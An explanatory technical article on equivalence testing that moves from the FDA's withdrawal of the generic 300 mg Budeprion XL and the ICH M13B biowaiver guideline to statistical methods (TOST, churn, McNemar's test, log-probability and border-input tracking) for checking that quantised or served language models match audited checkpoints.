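The agency also argued that depression often returns even in patients who stay on an effective drug. In earlier trials, 5% to 8% of such patients relapsed within about a month. At that rate, 500 to 800 of every 10,000 people who switched to the generic would get worse within about a month even if the two products were identical. Hundreds of thousands had switched, so the FDA considered relapse a far more likely explanation than the small differences in blood levels.

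This calculation shows that the complaints were weak evidence against the generic, but not that the products were equivalent. If the generic had failed an extra 1% of patients, it would have caused 100 more relapses per 10,000, too few to stand out given the range of 500 to 800 that the FDA already expected. Tod Cooperman, ConsumerLab.com's president, objected in *FDA's investigation of generic antidepressant called inadequate* that the agency had no bioequivalence data for the tablet people were complaining about.

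### The 300 mg trial

The FDA asked Impax and Teva to test the 300 mg tablet and to include patients who had reported problems. The companies began a trial but stopped it in late 2011, saying they couldn't recruit enough of these patients. By then the FDA had decided to pay for its own trial in 24 healthy adults. The results arrived in August 2012, and the following month the agency asked Impax to withdraw the tablet. According to Psychiatric News, the FDA acknowledged that it could have had the data sooner if it had been less cautious about running the study.

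HealthDay's *FDA Pulls One Generic Form of Wellbutrin Off the Market* (2012) reports that the generic's absorption was between 77% and 96% of the original's. HealthDay compares this range with the FDA's usual limits, which apply to a confidence interval, but doesn't call the range one. If it is the 90% confidence interval, the estimated ratio is its midpoint on the log scale, about 86%. ConsumerLab.com gives a ratio of 75% for peak concentration, without an interval.

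| Trial | Total exposure, generic / original | Peak concentration, generic / original |
|---|---|---|
| 150 mg, fasting | 98% (91.9% to 104.4%) | 89% (80.3% to 98.2%) |
| 150 mg, after a meal | 108% (101.4% to 115.4%) | 110% (103.2% to 118.0%) |
| 300 mg, FDA trial | about 86% (77% to 96%) | 75% (no interval given) |

The peak result fails the equivalence test whatever its missing interval was, because any interval around 75% includes values below 80%. The exposure result also fails, but less clearly, because most of its interval is inside the limits. The trial was precise enough for an equivalent product to pass. The 150 mg tablet had a fasting ratio of 98%, and an interval around that ratio with the same relative width as the exposure interval would run from about 88% to 109%, which is inside the limits.

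Using the equation above, dividing the 300 mg ratios by the fasting 150 mg ratios gives 0.84 for the peak and 0.88 for total exposure. If the original's peak doubled from 150 mg to 300 mg, the generic's rose by a factor of only about 1.7. The ratios come from separate trials with different volunteers, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that the FDA was wrong to assume that G and B were equal.

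The physical cause is less certain. In a 2013 request for research on the failure, which Gaffney quotes, the FDA noted that the generic had a different design and released its drug earlier in the gut. Sheldon Preskorn, a psychiatrist whom HealthDay interviewed, suggested that higher doses might not dissolve well there.

### The other four generics

The FDA had approved four more 300 mg generics based on trials at 150 mg. It suspected that the problem was specific to the Impax tablet, but asked the other makers to test theirs. The FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013) reports that the products from Actavis, Mylan and Par were equivalent to Wellbutrin XL 300 mg, and that the one from Watson was not. Watson agreed to withdraw its product.

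Two of the five extrapolations therefore failed when tested, although the evidence against Watson's tablet may be weaker. Pink Sheet's *Watson’s Bupropion XL Undone By Outlier Patient, Bankrupt CRO* (2013) attributes the tablet's failure to one unusual patient and a bankrupt research contractor. The FDA changed the tablet's rating to BX, a code for products whose data are insufficient to determine equivalence.

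*Withdrawal of Generic Budeprion for Nonbioequivalence* (Woodcock, Khan and Yu, 2012) announced that the FDA was also revising its recommendations for extended-release bupropion. In March 2013 the agency replaced the old guidance with five new drafts. *In Response to Bioequivalence Concerns, FDA Reissues Standards for Popular Antidepressant* (Gaffney, 2013) explains that companies could no longer use trials of a lower strength to win approval for a higher one.

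### Extending an approval to strengths nobody has tested

Regulators still allow some extrapolation between strengths, because testing every strength of every drug in people would be expensive and would expose more volunteers to drugs they don't need. A regulator's permission to skip a human trial is called a biowaiver. *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2026), known as M13B, is a guideline on biowaivers for additional strengths from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators agree on common standards. ICH adopted the final version on August 4, 2026, after a public consultation that began in March 2025. The remaining step is for regulators to implement it. M13B covers only tablets and similar products that release their drug immediately, so it would not have applied to Budeprion XL.

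Under M13B, a company must first show bioequivalence in people for at least one strength. It may then ask for a waiver for another strength if four things hold:

- The drug's levels in the blood rise in proportion to the dose. If they don't, the company may have to test more than one strength.
- The strengths contain the same ingredients in the same proportions, with small exceptions.
- The company makes them by the same kind of process.
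- They dissolve similarly in the laboratory.

The exceptions are narrow. In one of ICH's examples, a 10 mg tablet of a poorly soluble drug weighs 150 mg, so a 5 mg version should weigh 75 mg. The company's version weighs 88.7 mg, or 18.3% more. Each inactive ingredient's share is within its limit, but the total weight may be off by only 10% in this case, so the company needs a human trial or other evidence the regulator accepts.

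If the strengths differ too much in composition, a company can test the highest and lowest in people and ask for waivers for those in between. ICH calls this bracketing. The strengths in between must dissolve like one of the tested tablets, or at a rate between the two.

ICH is stricter about long chains of inference. Some drugs qualify for approval without any human trial, based only on their ingredients and laboratory data. ICH (2026) says in the questions and answers accompanying the guideline that such a product cannot be used to justify a waiver for another strength, because a "waiver on a waiver" would add too much uncertainty.

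Under M13B, companies mainly compare a generic's strengths with each other, which gives evidence about G. ICH generally doesn't ask them to examine whether the original's strengths behave in the same way, which is a question about B. But if public information, such as the original's label, shows that one strength is absorbed better than another, the company may have to run a separate human trial for each strength.

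Companies also use bioequivalence trials to support changes to a product's manufacturing process after approval, as Zhang (2024) notes in *ICH M13A*. The M13B principles also apply when a company adds a strength after approval. By then the batch from the original trial may have expired or run out, so ICH accepts a commercial batch for the laboratory comparison if it represents the product that passed the trial.

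### Comparing dissolution curves with f2

For the laboratory comparison, technicians put each tablet in up to 900 ml of liquid at body temperature, stir the liquid, and measure at several times how much of the drug has dissolved. They test at least 12 tablets of each strength in three liquids, with acidity ranging from about that of the stomach to that of the small intestine, and also by the company's routine quality-control method.

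If at least 85% of the drug dissolves within 15 minutes for both strengths, ICH treats them as similar without further calculation. Otherwise, the company calculates a similarity factor, f2:

f2 = 50 × log₁₀ { 100 / √[1 + (1/P) × Σ(Rⱼ − Tⱼ)²] }

P is the number of time points. Rⱼ is the average percentage dissolved at time j for the strength that passed testing in people, and Tⱼ is the same for the new strength. The part in square brackets is one plus the average squared gap between the curves. Identical curves give an f2 of 100, and a constant gap of ten percentage points gives almost exactly 50. The curves count as similar if f2 is from 50 to 100.

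Suppose the averages are as follows:

| Minutes | Tested strength | New strength | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 34% | 6 |
| 15 | 58% | 50% | 8 |
| 20 | 72% | 66% | 6 |
| 30 | 88% | 85% | 3 |

The squared gaps are 36, 64, 36 and 9, which average 36.25. Adding one and taking the square root gives 6.10. Dividing 100 by this gives 16.4, whose base-10 logarithm is 1.214. Multiplying that by 50 gives an f2 of about 61, so the strengths pass.

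Because f2 uses an average, the choice of time points can change the result. If the two tablets differ by 20, 12, 5 and 2 percentage points at four time points, f2 is 46 and the new strength fails. If the company adds four later measurements, when both tablets have almost finished dissolving and differ by only one percentage point, f2 rises to 53 and the same tablet passes. ICH therefore recommends using no more than six time points, and normally only one from the flat end of the curve.

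The f2 value is also only an estimate, and requiring it to be at least 50 makes no allowance for chance, unlike the two one-sided tests. ICH accepts this when the tablets vary little. If the standard deviation exceeds eight percentage points at any time point, it recommends bootstrapping, or recalculating f2 many times on random resamples of the data. The middle value must then be at least 50, and the lower end of the 90% confidence interval at least 46, which corresponds to a constant gap of about 12 percentage points.

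Even clearly passing a dissolution test shows only that tablets dissolve alike in a glass vessel. The bupropion generics also had to meet a dissolution condition, and two of them still failed bioequivalence tests in people at 300 mg.

### The same limit on tests of models

The FDA left Impax's 150 mg tablet on the market because the 300 mg trial didn't contradict the evidence for it. The original trials were valid for the strength they tested, but the claim of equivalence at 300 mg rested on a separate, incorrect argument about how the two products scale with dose.

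A valid comparison of two AI models likewise supports a match only under the conditions tested, unless a separate argument extends the result to other conditions. Suppose a tester uses short English prompts sent at night to show that a deployed model refuses harmful requests as reliably as the audited checkpoint. To extend the result to long prompts sent at midday, the tester needs evidence that the provider uses the same weights, precision and software for both. If the provider switches to a more heavily quantised copy when traffic is high, the result may not hold at midday, and sending more short prompts at night won't reveal the difference.

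## Quantised models tested on benchmark answers

A company that releases a quantised model usually publishes its benchmark scores next to the original's and calls the loss negligible. This is a claim of equivalence, which researchers can check with the two one-sided tests (TOST) that the FDA uses for generic drugs. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) applied TOST to 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, and audited 16 published claims that compression did no harm. Most of the comparisons use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects.

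### Gains and losses that cancel

Both models answer the same questions, so each question belongs in one of four groups. The table below shows the most extreme case Singh found of two models with the same score. It compares Baize, a 2023 model, with a 4-bit version of it on MMLU's 198 high-school geography questions.

| | Quantised model right | Quantised model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 51 | 34 | 85 |
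| Original wrong | 34 | 79 | 113 |
| Total | 85 | 113 | 198 |

The original and quantised models each answered 85 of 198 questions correctly (42.9%), so the quantised model's developer could truthfully report no change in accuracy. But the quantised model got 34 questions wrong that the original had got right, and the reverse happened on another 34, so the churn is 68/198, or 34%.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure for compressed language models and called the changes flips. It used seven benchmarks to compare six ways of quantising a model. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of the verdicts changed. Only one method, which stored the weights in 8 bits and kept the rest of the computation at 16 bits, caused almost no flips.

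The gains nearly match the losses, which is surprising. On a question with four options, changing a correct answer always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong answer has only about a one-in-three chance of making it right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most probable options. Quantisation shifts the probabilities slightly, which is most likely to change the answer when the gap is small. The gap tends to be smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more often. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, 5.0% of the correct answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

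Suppose the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. At those rates, quantisation would make 30 correct answers wrong and change 53 wrong answers. If a third of those 53 became right, the model would gain about 18 correct answers. Its accuracy would then fall by only 1.2 points, although 4.8% of its answers would have switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that usually more than a third become right, which brings gains and losses closer together.

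### Why churn sets the standard error

To run TOST on accuracy, a tester needs the change in accuracy and its standard error. Give each question a score of +1 if only the original gets it right, −1 if only the quantised model does, and 0 if the verdicts agree. The average score is the fall in accuracy, δ. The variance of a single question's score is

variance = churn − δ²

In most comparisons δ is a few points at most, so δ² is tiny and the variance is almost equal to the churn. With N questions,

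SE ≈ √(churn / N)

In the geography example this is √(0.343/198), or 4.2 percentage points. The 90% confidence interval extends almost seven points on either side of zero, so the model fails TOST at a margin of two points. A difference test on the same data gives a p-value of 1.0, the weakest possible evidence of a difference.

Testing both models on the same questions reduces the variance, just as giving both drugs to the same volunteers does. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to it. If the tester treated the two runs as separate samples, the variance per question would be 2p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, or 0.5 for a model that gets half the questions right. The median churn in Singh's MMLU comparisons was 0.14, less than a third of that.

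### How many questions a test needs

Singh calculates the number of questions from the churn and the margin m:

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × √churn / m]²

The first number is the critical value for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The second is supposed to give the test 80% power, on the assumption that the two models' true accuracies are equal. With a churn of 0.14 and a margin of two points,

n = 6.183 × 0.14 / 0.0004 ≈ 2,164

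Singh's stated power of 80% appears to be wrong. With 2,164 questions, the standard error is 0.80 points and the interval extends 1.32 points either side of the observed change. To pass TOST, the observed change must therefore be within 0.68 points of zero. If the models are truly equal, it will fall outside that range 40% of the time, 20% on each side, so the power is 60%.

The paper's appendix E.1 explains why 1.645 is the right critical value but doesn't address this second problem. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives a formula that splits the 20% chance of failure between the two sides, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) also splits it, but only when the true difference is zero. This correction raises the number of questions needed for 80% power by about 39%, to 2,998.

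The mistake affects only the planning of a test, not the 5% limit on false passes. But if a developer relied on the lower figure, two models of equal accuracy would fail the test twice as often as expected.

| Margin | Questions by Singh's formula (60% power) | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 962 | 1,333 |
| 2 points | 2,164 | 2,998 |
| 1 point | 8,656 | 11,990 |

The margin is squared in the formula, so halving it quadruples the number of questions. At this churn, the whole of MMLU is enough for a margin of about 0.9 points. A margin of half a point would take 48,000 questions, more than three times as many as MMLU contains.

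These figures assume that quantisation does not reduce accuracy. If the true loss is one point, only one point of the two-point margin remains, and a test with 2,164 questions passes a third of the time. The developer would then need about 8,656 questions for 80% power. The correct value to use here is 0.842, because the quantised model is very unlikely to fail by scoring too far above the original.

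### What the 1,707 comparisons show

Singh took question-by-question results from two public collections. The first, the archive of the Open LLM Leaderboard, covers models from around 2023 that volunteers had quantised. The second covers Red Hat's compressed versions of Llama 3.1, which have between 8 billion and 405 billion weights.

| | 2023 community models | Red Hat's Llama 3.1 models |
|---|---|---|
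| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median churn | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median change in accuracy | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Detectable difference | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

A few comparisons showed both equivalence and a detectable difference, so the last three rows add up to slightly more than 100%. Across both groups, the median churn was 12.0% and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, a ratio of about five. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

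The low rates of equivalence reflect the small size of the tests more than differences between the models. Singh treats each MMLU subject as a separate comparison, and these make up 1,311 of the 1,707 comparisons. The average subject has only 246 questions, so a model can't pass with a two-point margin if more than about 3.6% of its right-or-wrong verdicts change, even if the gains and losses cancel exactly. Many of these models might pass if tested on the whole exam.

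The fivefold ratio also depends on the size of the test. With 246 questions and a churn of 12%, chance alone would produce a change in accuracy of more than 1.5 points half the time, so much of the typical 2.2-point change could be noise. A longer test would have less of this noise but about the same churn, so the ratio would be higher.

Singh emphasises that churn, not difficulty, determines how many questions a test needs. The formula supports this, but the main example is less convincing. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, has a median churn of 4.8% in Singh's data and so needs about a third as many questions as MMLU. But judging by the number of comparisons per benchmark, all the MMLU results come from the 2023 models and all the GPQA results from Red Hat's, so GPQA's lower churn may reflect better quantisation. A tester with a recent model should measure its churn on a pilot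 sample instead of relying on the MMLU figure. At a churn of 4.8%, 1,028 questions would give 80% power at two points.

### Sixteen claims and no margins

For the audit, Singh searched papers on compression methods, official model cards and software vendors' documentation for claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. Singh found 17 such claims but dropped one because its supposed quotation did not appear in the source.

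None of the remaining 16 set a margin in advance. Ten described the result only in words such as "negligible", and six gave a number they had measured afterwards. One vendor came closest to a margin, remarking that "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact". None of the 16 released question-by-question results for the benchmarks behind its claim, although three did so for other benchmarks. Without those results, nobody outside the company can measure the churn or run TOST.

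Most of the tests were probably large enough. Singh could assess 11 of them, using a margin of two points and churn estimated from the 1,707 comparisons, and ten had enough questions. The paper that introduced GPTQ, a popular quantisation method, used 1,838 questions when the formula required 2,010. Singh considered this case borderline because a slightly lower estimate of churn would have made the test large enough. With the correction for power, the requirement rises to about 2,780, and the GPTQ test is too small even if its churn was at the lower quartile of the comparisons used for the estimate. The other ten tests are still large enough.

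Having enough questions means only that a test could have shown equivalence, and Singh did not run TOST on these claims. Still, the audit suggests that small samples were rarely the problem. The developers had not said what result would count as failure, and they had not published the details others would need to check their claims.

An earlier version of the audit counted four undersized tests. Singh had set each source's margin to the largest difference that source reported, but later withdrew the count because a measured result is not an agreed limit. The same objection applies to a developer who measures a loss of 0.7 points and then declares any loss under one point equivalent.

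### Looking for damage instead of equivalence

Kübler and colleagues use a difference test on the same two-by-two table. It is a version of McNemar's test, which counts only the questions on which the models disagree. The test is one-sided because they want to detect only damage, not improvement.

They tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. The table gives some of their results, with 90% intervals and TOST verdicts calculated from their published figures. A negative fall is an improvement.

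| Version | Churn | Fall in accuracy, points (90% interval) | McNemar's test | TOST at 1 point | TOST at 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 1.3% | −0.02 (−0.14 to 0.10) | No damage found | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | 8.7% | −0.04 (−0.35 to 0.27) | No damage found | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Original weights, 8-bit cache | 9.0% | 0.79 (0.48 to 1.10) | Worse | Not shown | Equivalent |
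| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.73 (1.37 to 2.09) | Worse | Not shown | Not shown |

The version with the 8-bit cache has the same weights as the original. It differs only in a serving software setting that makes the model store its working memory of earlier tokens, and calculate with it, at lower precision. McNemar's test finds very strong evidence of damage (p = 0.00002), but the loss is small enough to pass TOST with a margin of two points. Whether this model still matches the audited one depends on the choice of margin, which further testing cannot settle.

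A much larger failure also seems to have come from the serving software. A 4-bit version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 scored 17.7% when run in vLLM, compared with 57.2% for the original model. The score fell much less when Kübler and colleagues ran the same file in a different program, so they suspect a bug in vLLM.

They also recommend leaving out questions on which the models are unlikely to differ, since these cost money and add nothing to a difference test. A tester who does this before running TOST has to adjust the margin. If half the questions are removed, and none of their answers would have changed, both the churn and the loss of accuracy double. A two-point margin on the full benchmark therefore corresponds to a four-point margin on the shorter one.

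### Whether flips matter by themselves

Kübler and colleagues object to using flips as a sign of damage, because answers also flip when nobody has compressed the model. In their tests, running the original again flipped 1.3% of the verdicts, and changing the software, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU flipped between 2.4% and 2.8%. The FP8 version had almost as many flips as the one with the 8-bit cache, but no loss of accuracy. A rule that rejected any model with more than 5% of its verdicts flipped would have rejected both. They argue that flips, unlike accuracy, have no principled null hypothesis.

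This objection is good if the only concern is whether the model has become less accurate, but weaker if the aim is to show that a served model matches the audited checkpoint. The FP8 version changed 8.7% of the verdicts, at least three times as many as any uncompressed rerun, so it behaves differently even though its average is the same. An equivalence test for churn would require choosing a limit above the noise floor, but equivalence tests for accuracy also depend on a chosen limit.

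Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely resembles what users do, but most users want more than multiple-choice answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations graded by GPT-4, compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. Churn is therefore a useful warning, although it can't show whether any particular change is harmful.

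Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose a related measure called correctness agreement, which is the share of questions that both models get right. If two models each score 60%, their correctness agreement can be anything from 20% to 60%. It contains the same information as churn once the two accuracies are known:

churn = original's accuracy + quantised model's accuracy − 2 × correctness agreement

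Churn is easier to interpret than correctness agreement, because a model that gets 60% of questions right can't have a correctness agreement above 60%, even with itself. Rababah and colleagues seem to have overlooked this when they reported their highest agreement, 68.2% on a science exam, as a flip rate of 31.8%. That figure includes questions that both models got wrong. The models' accuracies were 80.8% and 71.0%, so the churn was 15.4%.

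Even that may be too high. In their results for Llama 3.1 8B on the same exam, accuracy falls from 81.1% to 64.2% with 8-bit weights and then barely changes down to 3 bits. Rounding errors should get worse as the number of bits falls, so a more likely explanation is that the original and quantised versions were tested differently. This is especially likely because none of the 8-bit versions of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that Kübler and colleagues took from Red Hat lost more than 0.11 points.

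### One method, several different models

GPTQ and AWQ both run a small calibration sample of text through a model to help decide how to round its weights. Singh tested whether the choice of sample affects which method performs better. Singh gave both methods the same 128 passages from a large collection of web text and repeated the process with five different random samples. The test covered four models on two benchmarks, MMLU and 1,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

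In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the sample. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, GPTQ was ahead by 2.2, 1.6, 0.2 and 1.2 points with four samples and behind by 2.3 points with the fifth. On average it was 0.58 points ahead, but the two methods' verdicts differed on 17.7% of the questions.

Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K, where 1,000 questions are too few to measure such small gaps reliably. At a churn of 17.7%, the standard error is 1.3 points. The MMLU evidence is stronger, because the spread between calibration samples there was 5.5 to 17.5 standard errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ led by 1.4 to 4.7 points with four samples, and GPTQ led by 1.8 points with the fifth.

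The GPTQ versions of Llama 3.2 3B differed from each other by as much as 6.4 points on MMLU, even though their calibration text came from the same source. A passing result therefore applies only to the file of quantised weights that was tested. If the developer quantises the model again with new calibration text, the new file needs its own test.

The tester also has to score both models the same way. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting final answers from the same responses raised a model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

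### Choosing a margin in accuracy points

Singh fixed the two-point margin before the analysis, but other researchers have used much wider ones. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses five points to compare models, and also reports the results at three and seven to show whether the choice matters. *NOLLI* (2026), which presents a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses ten points to test whether the puzzles are equally hard in both languages. McNemar's test found a difference for four models, the largest being 4.8 points, but all four passed the equivalence test. Ten points may be reasonable for comparing the difficulty of puzzles, but it would be a very wide margin for a model that is supposed to be a copy.

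The margin could instead be based on how much the original model's score varies. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) call a quantised model "task-lossless" if its accuracy stays within the variation that random sampling causes in the original, which they put at about 1% of the score. For a model that scores 70%, that is 0.7 percentage points. At a churn of 0.14, TOST would need about 24,500 questions to show equivalence within that margin. As with the FDA's scaled limits, noisy measurements of the original would widen the margin.

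Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no better basis for a margin should use the smallest effect that their resources allow them to test. That would be a bad rule for a company certifying its own product, because the company could loosen the standard by testing fewer questions. With 250 questions and a churn of 0.14, the rule would give a margin of 6.9 points.

A safety audit can sometimes supply a better margin. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a test of dangerous skills, and the audited model scored 47%. The audit's conclusion may no longer hold if the served model scores three or more points higher. A lower score would not matter for this purpose, so a one-sided test is enough. Lakens notes that the limits in an equivalence test don't have to be symmetric.

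A margin of two percentage points can also be far too wide when the behaviour is rare. If the audited model complies with 0.5% of harmful requests, a served model that complies with 2.4% would be within that margin, despite giving nearly five times as many harmful responses.

### What a pass at two points certifies

Passing an equivalence test with a two-point margin is good evidence that the quantised model's average accuracy is within two points of the original's on questions like those in the benchmark. This helps someone who wants to know whether a cheaper model is roughly as capable. A pass also rules out a badly damaged copy, such as the 4-bit Llama that lost 39 points.

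Passing an equivalence test on overall accuracy doesn't rule out a complete failure in one subject. An average MMLU subject accounts for 1.75% of the questions. If the original model gets 60% of that subject's questions right and the quantised model gets none, overall accuracy falls by only 1.05 points. With all 14,042 questions and a churn of 14%, the confidence interval for the drop would extend to about 1.6 points, and the quantised model would pass. Setting a margin for each subject would catch this failure, but each subject would need its own sample of a few thousand questions at the same churn.

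Churn does not count changes from one wrong answer to another, and Dutta and colleagues calculate that including them would raise the figure for MMLU by 43%. A pass also does not show how far the model's probabilities have moved. Helcig and colleagues preserved benchmark accuracy with as few as 3.3 bits per weight, but needed five to six bits to keep next-token probabilities almost the same.

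## Comparing logits and log-probabilities before a token is chosen

The probabilities that a model computes before it chooses a token can change a lot without changing its benchmark answers. Comparing these probabilities directly reveals much smaller changes than comparing answers does, and takes far fewer queries. Using them to show that a served model matches the audited checkpoint is harder, because the tester has to know how much they can change before the model's behaviour changes.

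### Detecting changes with a one-letter prompt

The log-probability tracking method of Chauvin and colleagues uses the prompt "x" and asks for a single token. The tester ignores the token and records the log-probabilities that the API returns for the most likely candidates. Because these vary slightly between identical requests, the tester sends the prompt ten times to each model, or ten times to the same endpoint on each of two dates.

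The tester then averages each token's log-probability over the ten replies from each model and calculates

S = (1/K) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the two models' averages for token i, and K is the number of different tokens in all the lists. A token missing from a reply's list gets the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.

A permutation test turns S into a p-value. If the models are the same, it makes no difference which replies came from which model. A program therefore shuffles the 20 replies into two random groups many times, recalculating S each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as in the real data.

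Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models, made by further training, removing weights or adding random noise. The method could detect the smallest change from ordinary fine-tuning, which was one training step on one conversation. The table below compares it with two other methods. The AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for one sample an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

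| Method | What the tester compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Scores for one token | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Benchmark | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Text comparison | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate overall than the algebra questions, but it costs less than a two-thousandth as much. It was clearly more sensitive to missing weights. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions required the removal of one in 16 and the text comparison required the removal of half. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

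The team also sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers, for more than four months in total. For these endpoints, they used a much stricter rule than a small p-value, reporting a change only if S was both above 1.0, which corresponds to probabilities changing by a typical factor of 2.7, and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change, so it is unclear how many of the 37 were real.

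One prompt is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning or quantising a model usually alters all of its weights, which shifts the probabilities after almost any prompt. A shift after the prompt "x" shows that two models differ, but finding no shift is weak evidence about how they answer harmful requests.

### Border inputs

Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) achieved similar sensitivity from text alone by using "border inputs", which are prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied.

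Suppose the first token's logit is higher than the second's by g, and no other token matters. At temperature T, the first token's probability is

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−g / T)]

At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens tied for the highest logit each have a 50% probability. If a change to the model raises the first token's logit by just 0.02, its probability rises to 88%. But if that token's logit was already 1.0 higher, the same change has no visible effect, because the model was already choosing that token practically every time.

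In this two-token case, the paper's measure of how easily a test can detect a small change is

p(1 − p) × (change in g)² / T²

As the temperature approaches zero, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 for a tie, so the measure grows without limit. For any other prompt, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the measure falls to zero.

Exact ties between the top logits are more common than expected because low-precision arithmetic rounds nearby logits to the same value. When logits are nearly tied, server noise can change which token ranks first. Among 20,000 very short prompts, the researchers found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs, where the top tokens are tied or nearly tied, depending on the model. To find border inputs through an API, they sent each one-token prompt three times at temperature zero and kept the prompts that got different replies. This method found at least one border input for 78%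 of 131 endpoints.

With five border inputs and three replies to each, the method had an AUC of 0.87 for detecting a single step of fine-tuning. The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog supports one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

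Border inputs are good for detecting that a model has changed, but they give a poor estimate of what users experience. The model rates two tied tokens as about equally likely, so a switch from one to the other often doesn't matter. The tester also picked these prompts because their answers flip easily, so their flip rate greatly overstates how often answers change on ordinary prompts.

### Harmless changes that a difference test detects

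Both methods are difference tests, and almost any change of software or hardware makes their null hypothesis false. Suppose a token's log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.05 between identical requests, and moving the model to a new type of GPU raises the average by 0.02. That would change a probability of 50% to 51%. With ten requests to each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.05 × √(2/10) = 0.022, and the test will probably miss the change. With 1,000 requests to each, it is 0.0022, and the change is about nine standard errors from zero.

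Monitoring of the 189 endpoints probably flagged at least one harmless change. At one endpoint, the text of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the cause was a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

The minimum of 1.0 for S prevents many alarms about trivial changes, but it doesn't make the method an equivalence test. An endpoint that triggers no alarm might still have shifted by 0.9, or its scores might be too noisy for anyone to tell whether it has shifted.

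### An equivalence test on a distance

The simplest equivalence test applies TOST to the average difference in log-probability, but it can miss differences in opposite directions because they cancel. Average bioequivalence has the same weakness. Suppose the log-probability of a refusal is 0.5 higher in the served model than in the audited one on half the prompts and 0.5 lower on the other half. The average difference is zero, so a large enough test would pass the model.

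A distance avoids this because it can't be negative. The tester might take the absolute difference for each prompt and average those. If D is the true average distance and m is the margin, the hypotheses are

H₀: D ≥ m

H₁: D < m

One test is enough, since the distance D can't be too low. The served model passes if the upper 95% confidence bound for D is below m.

The tester draws prompts at random from the test-prompt distribution, runs both models several times on each, and calculates one distance per prompt. The average of these distances estimates D, and their spread across prompts gives the standard error. Treating every token as a separate measurement would make the standard error too small, because each token in a reply depends on the ones before it. For this reason, *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a method for checking hosted models, uses the complete reply as the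 statistical unit.

Noise also makes distances look larger than they are. In the example above, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and ten requests each, two identical models would have an average absolute difference of about 0.018 per token. One remedy is to average more runs. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, compared different software for attention, one of the main calculations in a language model. As they averaged more runs, the estimated distance kept shrinking when two settings actually ran the same code, but levelled off above zero when the code differed.

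Wu and colleagues instead simulate the distance their method would give if nothing had changed, and subtract it. They keep the negative results, because replacing them with zero would push the average up again. An uncorrected distance can make a good copy fail, but it doesn't help a bad one pass. Subtracting too much helps a bad copy pass, so the auditor should check how the tester estimated the correction.

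### Setting the margin from the noise floor

The margin m still needs a value, and an average difference of, say, 0.1 in log-probability has no obvious meaning. One solution is to make it a multiple of the noise floor, much as the FDA scales its limits for highly variable drugs. If D₀ is the distance between two runs of the audited checkpoint and c is the chosen multiple, the served model passes when the upper confidence bound for

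D − c × D₀

is below zero. The noise floor is itself an estimate, and this form of the test takes its uncertainty into account.

Suppose the distance between the served and audited models is 0.08, the distance between two runs of the audited model is 0.05, and c is 2. The estimate is 0.08 − 2 × 0.05 = −0.02. If the standard deviation across prompts is 0.12, a test with 200 prompts has a standard error of 0.0085 and an upper bound of −0.006, so the served model passes. With 50 prompts, the upper bound is +0.008, so the tester hasn't shown equivalence.

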